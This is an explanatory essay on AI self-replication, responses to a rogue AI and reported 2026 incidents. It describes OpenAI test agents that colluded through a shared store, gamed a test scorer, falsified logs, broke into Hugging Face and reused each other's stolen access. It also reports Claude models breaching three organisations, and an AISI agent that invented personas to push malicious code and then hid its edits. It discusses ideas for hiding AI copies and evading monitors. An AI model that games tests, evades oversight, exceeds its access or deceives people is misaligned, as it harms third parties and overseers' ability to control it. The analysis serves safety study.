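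AI models have quickly improved on tests of the skills they would need to replicate themselves. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a selection of these tests, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new computers and staying there. The tests were simplified versions of what an AI would have to do in reality, and the institute had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to.

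In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested whether language models could break into another computer on a test network and set up a working AI there.

| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
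| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates leave out the runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. Their results therefore don't show whether they could spread themselves.

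Several Qwen models copied themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. It needs only one data-centre processor. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy could have continued.

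The test computers were easy targets. Each had a deliberate weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the models which computer to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding computers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. But companies have released much stronger models since these tests, so the reported success rates may already be lower than current models would achieve.

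Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intruder. But an AI that can copy itself in an hour still won't spread quickly if it rarely finds a suitable computer. Whether the number of copies grows depends on how many new ones each copy makes before somebody removes it. If a copy lasts 10 days and finds a suitable computer every 20 days, it makes half a new copy on average, and the copies die out. If it finds one every five days, it makes two, and the number of copies keeps doubling until suitable computers run short.

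Humans can win without finding every copy of the AI at once. They need to remove copies fast enough, or fix enough of the weaknesses that let them in, that each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average. But this works poorly against dormant copies, which can outlast the search without spreading.

### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper written for RAND, considers three options for the United States if an AI were spreading around the world and about to cause a catastrophe. Each might work worldwide, and one country could conceivably use it alone at short notice.

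The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to try to disable the hardware the AI runs on with their electromagnetic pulses. A pulse near its peak strength, about 50,000 volts per metre, could induce 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components connected to it.

But the computers that matter most are indoors. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may have especially good shielding. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Each explosion's field would also exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced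 out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people need to survive and fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, it might recover first. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks if the United States knew which places to target, cutting off their electricity would probably be better.

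Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet in order to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together.

- Governments could interfere with the system that networks use to tell each other where to send data. This would probably require control of nearly all of the largest network companies at the same time, and many of them are outside the United States. The AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
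- They could attack the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could store the numbers and never need the names.
- They could physically disconnect the internet's main junctions. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some of it.

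Any of these could interrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and military communications. None would delete the AI, so people would still have to find and destroy the remaining copies, without the internet to coordinate their efforts.

Vermeer's third option is to use other AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Either program might do less damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and a hunter could run on whole data centres while its target had to use whatever processors it could find.

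Neither tool exists yet. A hunter with strict limits might lose to an opponent without any, but one with fewer limits could itself escape control. Vermin would compete with legitimate programs as well as with the AI, and the AI could exploit any off switch built into them. Vermeer still considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options.

Vermeer concludes that existing methods may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. This is a serious problem for the view that a president could end the crisis with a single order. It is weaker evidence about smaller episodes, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. He also assumed that the AI might survive without human maintenance, which rules out one of the optimists' best arguments. And he looked for measures the United States could take quickly and alone.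 Countries that had agreed on a plan beforehand could respond together in many places, with less damage.

### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which humans have lost control if regaining it would be either extremely costly or impossible. He argues that governments need a plan for regaining control in case doing so is extremely costly. They also have to change the world beforehand to prevent a loss of control that would be impossible to reverse, since no plan would help afterwards.

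Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss of control, nothing is deliberately resisting, but many AIs might, for example, react to one another too fast for humans to follow. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. In an adversarial case, an AI is working against the people trying to stop it. He says they should take increasingly drastic steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

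The mildest steps affect at most one data centre. The next level includes shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network. At the highest level, governments would shut down essential infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve this for an imminent threat of human disempowerment.

Gruetzemacher also separates containing an AI from neutralising it. Cutting the power may stop an AI from acting, but it could start again when the power returns. He imagines one that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices and leaves behind a program that reassembles it once the news reports that the emergency is over. It would then come back knowing why it had failed the first time. If reversal includes removing the AI's means of seizing power again, it therefore requires neutralising the AI. The surest method would be to permanently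 shut down or replace some of the infrastructure, but people would be under great pressure to turn it back on.

Whether taking back what an AI has seized would be difficult or impossible depends on choices that people make before the crisis. If a power station has a manual shutdown that no software can override, humans can still stop it after an AI has taken over its computers. Gruetzemacher also suggests building robots that stop working unless humans regularly renew their authorisation. An AI could try to get around such measures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge of them, so the measures reduce the number of cases where recovery is impossible but don't eliminate them.

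Preparation also affects whether leaders would be willing to order a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown would certainly stop an AI but do $2 trillion of damage, and the AI would do $10 trillion of damage if left running. Leaders who care only about expected damage should order the shutdown once they are more than 20% sure that the threat is real. If stores of food and backup generators cut the shutdown's damage to $500 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. If the shutdown has only an even chance of working, both thresholds double. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI might be less willing to attempt a takeover if it believed humans could bear the damage from responding.

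At least in 2025, governments were not ready to make such decisions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. By then, an episode that would have been easy to reverse may have become extremely damaging.

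### When AIs could do without people

Humans would lose much of their physical advantage if AIs could maintain their own hardware. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres. The AIs would need robots or other machines already in place, as well as the intelligence to do these jobs.

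Cotra thinks AIs might reach this point within five years and are more likely than not to reach it within ten. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that robots' bodies are closer to good enough than their brains, and AI is improving the brains quickly. Lee thinks robots' hands are still far worse than ours, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. Six years before the conversation, he saw small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

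The number of robots matters as well. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year, double their output every year, and the robots never wear out. There will be about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after 14. If output triples every year instead, there will be nearly 300 million after ten years. Cotra says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but she agrees with Lee that they aren't very useful yet. The ten-year forecast therefore depends on very fast growth starting soon, unless the AIs can manage with few robots or invent something better. Cotra takes that last possibility seriously and mentions tiny machines that would copy themselves much as bacteria do.

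Lee's other objection is that many skills aren't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs in these skills because chips are so profitable, and that future AIs may be able to work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is more convincing for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable industries that supply them.

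An AI that still needs people can't kill everyone without eventually destroying itself, but it could disempower them. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could take over and stay in control while humans still did essential physical work. Tens of millions of workers could stop such an AI by refusing to work, but only if enough of them refused together, and many would also be cutting off their own electricity and water. If the AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to threaten or recruit them. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, since somebody has to be at each mine and climb each telephone pole.

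The number of people an AI needs may be a better guide to the danger than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society by instructing humans through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

### What would settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about things people could measure. Somani and colleagues want AI developers to hold regular exercises and governments to keep track of computing resources. An exercise in which officials talk through a crisis, as they did in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, can reveal disagreements and missing plans, but not whether a shutdown switch works. To find that out, operators would have to disconnect a real data centre, preferably without much warning, and time how long it took. Any shutdown switch required by law would need the same test.

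Drills could also test how well people find hidden copies. Organisers could hide 100 harmless programs on a network and ask a team to remove them. If the team found 90, it would have only about a 4% chance of finding every copy of a rogue AI that had hidden 30 copies equally well. Even that estimate might be too high, because a capable AI would hide its copies better than the organisers hid their programs.

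An inventory of large computing sites would show how many places responders would have to reach, who could turn each one off, and which hospitals or power stations depended on it. It would miss small models on ordinary computers, so its value depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. Cotra wants a similar map of everything that keeps AI running, from mines to power stations, with a count of the people still essential to it. If researchers updated the map every year, they could see whether that number was falling towards the thousands.

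The hardest thing to measure is how long a society could withstand a large shutdown and how quickly it could recover. Incidents such as the one that led Hugging Face to rebuild a computing cluster in 2026 provide some evidence, but restoring one company's computers is much easier than restarting a country. Utilities could test whether they can restart part of a power grid without the internet, and hospitals could find out how many days they can work without outside computers. If hospitals could last only three days but finding the AI's copies took two weeks, even an off switch that worked perfectly would not be enough.

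## What the AI agent break-outs of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of the month, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that agents in their own tests had also acted against real people or organisations. Until then, the debate over whether AI power-seeking would stay limited had rested mostly on theory, historical comparisons and laboratory tests.

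### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have a copy, so it left a note in a shared store from which OpenAI's agents fetched software. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. On 26 May agents also used the store to reach the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this at about that time, but in early July the leaders who dealt with security incidents still didn't understand its significance.

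On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI can break into software. Each task names a weakness, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The next day, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and its message board, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents then used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

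Agents regained internet access just after midnight and had a new message board by the following afternoon. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs the next few days. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 7 and 13 July.

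On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and posted them on the board. The next day agents broke into the company's systems, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several clusters.

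At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had picked out as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing many of them running out of budget at once. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

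Also on 13 July, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access to the software store. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to get the same access. They then used that access to take full administrator control of a research cluster.

### Agents that already had the answer

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. But the later investigation, summarised by Greenblatt (2026), found that within about four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's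 version of the test didn't include, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. This is power-seeking, and it supports what Thorstad calls goal pursuit, the claim that intelligent agents would pursue things like power, but not the catastrophic version of that claim.

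The agents' behaviour also resembles that of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which has made its ten paperclips but keeps gathering resources to be more certain that it has. Passing a test is a modest goal, but hundreds of agents pursuing it broke into another company because they could not be sure that they had passed. A modest goal limits what an AI does only if the AI can tell when it has achieved the goal, or gives up when it can't tell.

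These agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to find the board and take part.

In July, the agents divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to find out something for the others. This is evidence against Redwood Research's expectation that copies of an AI would not usually work towards a common goal, though it's hard to say how selfless the agents were. Several of those that took risks thought they had already ruined their own chances. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating carried over from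 training in which agents were meant to work in teams.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. This fits Carlsmith's warning that copies of a model are likely to go wrong together. But OpenAI's August post on the incident quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. It also quotes an exchange in which one agent vetoed another's plan to email a researcher because it considered the plan manipulative. Even so, in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

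This evidence has gaps. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what happened on 19 July. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not question the main model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers, to read it. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The counts of how many agents took part are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of their motives.

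### Who noticed and what ended it

The July announcement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own systems, which could easily suggest that both companies caught the agents in the act. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page report and METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These fuller accounts described the discovery differently.

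Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which says that an autonomous AI system was responsible but that the company did not know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data had been affected. OpenAI's own alert, about activity inside OpenAI, came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Its staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service.

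Hugging Face was also only partly responsible for stopping the attack. By the time it locked the agents out, most had already left. Some may also have been starting to give up, since the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Nobody knows how much further the agents would have got if the main coordinators had kept running on 12 July.

OpenAI ended the later activity deliberately. On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages, blocked the test from running, and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack. They later found one more version, which was getting little use, on the company's own computers and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after the clean-up began.

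The clean-up of 5 and 6 July was only a partial reversal, because agents could still start again. It erased the messages, but the main model had been in training while agents were using the old board, and it soon made a new one. After the lockout on 13 July, the material left in OpenAI's store was enough for a different model to start again. Only the third attempt at reversal targeted the models as well as their access.

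### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the immediate cause was misconfigured test environments.

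These agents were trying to complete hacking exercises, much as OpenAI's were. But Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. If so, they differ from OpenAI's agents, many of which recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. An AI that mistakes a real company for a practice target is dangerous, but correcting its mistake might be enough to stop it.

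The earliest break-in happened in April, and nobody at Anthropic intervened at the time. The company began its review and suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

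Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that were affected, according to law firm Lowenstein Sandler's note *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The six runs covered three incidents, so at least one break-in involved more than one run. The rate is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one more break-in. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) notes that the review looked specifically for models that had reached the internet. It would have missed any that misbehaved without going online, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher.

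### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. None of the agents broke out, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop models from hacking.

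| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is only mildly reassuring. If each of those 44 runs had a 5% chance of going wrong, there would still be about a one in ten chance that none did. The nine bad runs of Mythos 5 don't give a precise rate either, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and some later agents built on what it had done.

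In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents were trying to solve the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, which fits the pattern at OpenAI. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

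The behaviour started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public announcement. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. By then one agent had publicly offered to work with others and explained in public messages how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

### Narrow aims, weak safeguards and repaired damage

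OpenAI and AISI both concluded that their agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic's agents apparently were too. None of the three traced the behaviour to a plan to escape human control. On this reading, the incidents are an extreme form of cheating. They happened because people gave very persistent agents impossible or badly described tasks, told them to hack, and removed some of the usual restraints.

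OpenAI has some evidence that the restraints matter. After the incident, it repeated the test using the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In early experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. A reduction of that size would help a great deal, but it might not have prevented the incident, because a single agent started the main message board. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of 40,000 agents would join an attack. A hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 1,200 to 12.

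The damage was also limited, and the companies repaired most of it. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The damage looks far smaller than the $1.4 billion threshold for Stix and colleagues' middle grade of loss of control. But the companies can't undo the exposure of private data, which the agents copied and in some cases placed in public datasets.

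Hugging Face's response gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders would have AI too. An AI system helped flag the intrusion, and AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the commercial models that the company tried first blocked its requests, because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. Defenders who had not prepared a model to run themselves would have lost time.

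### Late detection, a lucky ending and agents that resumed

Detection was slow in every case except one.

| What the agents did | Began | First effective response by the developer or tester | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the first message board at OpenAI | 12 May | OpenAI rebuilt the store on 5 and 6 July | Nearly eight weeks |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI realised its agents might be responsible on 20 July | Nine days |
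| Carried out the first Claude break-in | April | Anthropic began its review on 23 July | About three months |
| Acted against real people in AISI's tests | 25 July | AISI ended the runs on 28 July | Three days |

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but it is easier to catch an incident that has already happened, and OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert is also of little use if people don't act on it, and on 27 June staff received one, found the message board, and let the test continue.

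Chance also played a part. The main attack lost its coordinators, and nobody has explained why. At AISI, the worst outcome depended on whether one volunteer accepted a piece of code. The institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

The strongest reason for worry is that agents resumed one another's work. Carlsmith suggested that an AI with a short task would have little reason to seek power, because it would run out of time to use it. In these cases the agents' tasks lasted a few days at most, but their notes, accounts and stolen keys lasted longer, and other agents used them. At OpenAI, the agents that did so did not even run on the same model. A group of short-lived agents can therefore build up access over weeks even though none of them plans that far ahead. Cotra's route to takeover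 would need something like this and also a lasting loyalty, which nobody has shown in these agents.

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI now calls the July incident a warning shot. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two companies' disclosures within nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern. AISI's report weakens that objection. So does METR's earlier work, which had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

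The calmer reading is probably right about the agents' aims, and the more worried one about how well people were monitoring them. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of reversal, one of the five ways that AI power-seeking can fall short. But the agents' narrow aims and the sudden end of many of their runs did much to limit the break-in before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

### What the cases can't tell us about more capable systems

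OpenAI's agents were never a rogue deployment in the full sense, because the company had started their runs and hosted the models on its own computers. It could stop them by ending the runs and restricting access to the models. The July incident therefore provides very little evidence about how hard it would be to stop an AI that had copied itself to computers its developer did not control.

The agents also made little effort to hide from people. At least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries, mostly as obvious tests. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and they wrote about it openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues admit that they could have missed more skilful tampering. A more capable AI that wanted to deceive its developers might not write down its plans,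 and a method that works on agents that do may fail on it.

People can study only the incidents they find. Anthropic might still not know about its three break-ins if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. If companies report more incidents next year, the reason could be that their agents are behaving worse or that their searches have improved. The agents of 2026 acted at the first opportunity, so people can learn nothing from them about an AI that would wait for a better opportunity.

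The cases also do not prove that more capable agents will behave worse. Such agents might solve more of their tasks honestly, or recognise an impossible task and say so, which OpenAI is now trying to train its models to do. But they might also find a general way to fool the scorer, which these agents did not do during the week that the investigators studied. The investigation did not cover whether the same agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. That question matters most for predicting what their successors will do, and METR wants independent researchers to help investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

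## Do societies correct course after a warning?

Even if AI agents become more dangerous, people may get better at stopping them. Aircraft and medicines became safer partly because deaths led companies to recall faulty products, governments to pass laws and engineers to change their designs. Optimists expect each episode of AI power-seeking to lead to recalls, laws, treaties and safer designs that make the next episode less dangerous. Carlsmith calls this corrective feedback. It is one of his reasons for hoping that humanity could avoid permanent disempowerment even if AI did a trillion dollars of damage.

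Learning matters a great deal if there are many episodes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten episodes and the first has a 10% chance of permanently escaping human control. If that chance never changes, the probability that humans contain all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it halves after each episode, the probability is about 81%.

| How the chance of escape changes | Chance that humans contain all ten |
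|---|---|
| Halves after each episode | 81% |
| Halves after every second episode | 67% |
| Stays at 10% | 35% |
| Grows by a fifth after each episode | 4% |

Even with the fastest learning in the table, more than half of the remaining danger comes from the first episode, before anyone has learned anything. In the last row, people may be learning, but AIs improve faster than the safeguards do.

### Nuclear power, cloning and climate change

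Carlsmith gives nuclear power and human cloning as examples of technologies that societies have held back. Nuclear power fits the optimists' claim better, because accidents helped turn people against it. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last three in 2023. But China kept building reactors, and Japan has restarted more than a dozen of those it shut down after the disaster.

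Human cloning shows that people can give up a technology without waiting for an accident. Many countries banned reproductive cloning after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. But cloning was easy to give up because few people wanted a clone of themselves, and no country feared that its rivals would grow rich or powerful by cloning people.

Carlsmith's counterexample is climate change. Governments signed a United Nations treaty on it in 1992, yet the world now emits far more carbon dioxide each year than it did then. Countries can understand a problem and still fail to fix it if the benefits of carrying on are immediate and each wants the others to make the sacrifices.

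AI has a similar problem, since companies expect huge profits from it and governments worry that their rivals won't slow down. But billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AIs. That should make AI development easier to regulate, at least until many more companies can build dangerous systems.

### Why people often waste warnings

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in August 2025 that warnings about AI had so far changed very little. AIs had lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and If Anyone Builds It describes humanity's response as "a collective shrug". They accept that these warnings came in the least worrying form possible, since the AIs misbehaved only some of the time and in contrived situations.

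Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Covid-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. Such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

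A shock can also produce the wrong response. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow it and used the attacks as an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning about AI would help only if people in government already had a good plan.

One of their examples has since become more encouraging. In 2025 they complained that chatbots were still feeding users' delusions months after several highly publicised cases. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes a later study in which Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, tested several generations of chatbots on simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%. The leading companies' current models never explicitly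 endorsed suicide, which some earlier models had done in 2 or 3% of cases.

Platformer credits public concern and a string of lawsuits for this improvement, which shows that AI companies can correct a dangerous behaviour without fully understanding its cause. But the harm had identifiable victims who could sue, and researchers could measure it by talking to the chatbots. It would be harder to correct an AI that behaved well whenever it thought somebody was watching. Progress was also uneven, since Grok 4.5 still reinforced delusions in 36% of conversations.

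Whether a warning leads to effective action depends on more than the amount of damage. One framework lists eight conditions. The event has to occur, and early enough for people to act on it. It has to make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people who weren't already worried. People have to recognise that AI was responsible and want to restrain it, instead of building more AI to defend themselves. Somebody also has to have a workable policy ready.

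Covid-19 did not meet one of these conditions, because people could not agree on what had caused it. They could also disagree about the cause of an AI-assisted pandemic. A cyberattack on the power grid would be easier to blame on AI, but governments might respond by buying better AI for defence.

The Hugging Face break-in met some of the conditions. OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and the agents' cooperation surprised even some experts. But nobody died, and most people could ignore it. The reaction was also mixed. In July, nearly 1,400 technology company employees asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that provides AI for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

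### What the AI companies changed

The 2026 break-outs happened because agents would go to extreme lengths to pass a test, so measures that change what agents try to do address the cause. Monitoring, isolation and off switches can stop an attempt without changing what the agent is trying to do, so it may try again.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wider monitoring and stronger isolation | In use and still expanding | Symptom |
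| OpenAI's changes to training | Under way | Cause, if they work |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Symptom |
| European Commission's investigations | Planned but not opened | Neither yet |
| Paris Call | Signed, with no deadlines | Mostly symptom |

OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety concerns. The Hugging Face break-in was only part of the reason. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules, which required a pause.

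The safeguards add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Automated monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the run. This is an improvement on 27 June, when staff let the test continue after an alert.

OpenAI has also widened its monitoring. In August it began requiring monitors to read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes several layers of monitoring, including probes of a model's internal activity, AI investigators and human staff.

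Outsiders have tested this system too. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring in place on 21 July. Finding such gaps before an agent exploits them is a good sign. But AISI has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so OpenAI will have to keep improving its system just to keep it as effective as it is now.

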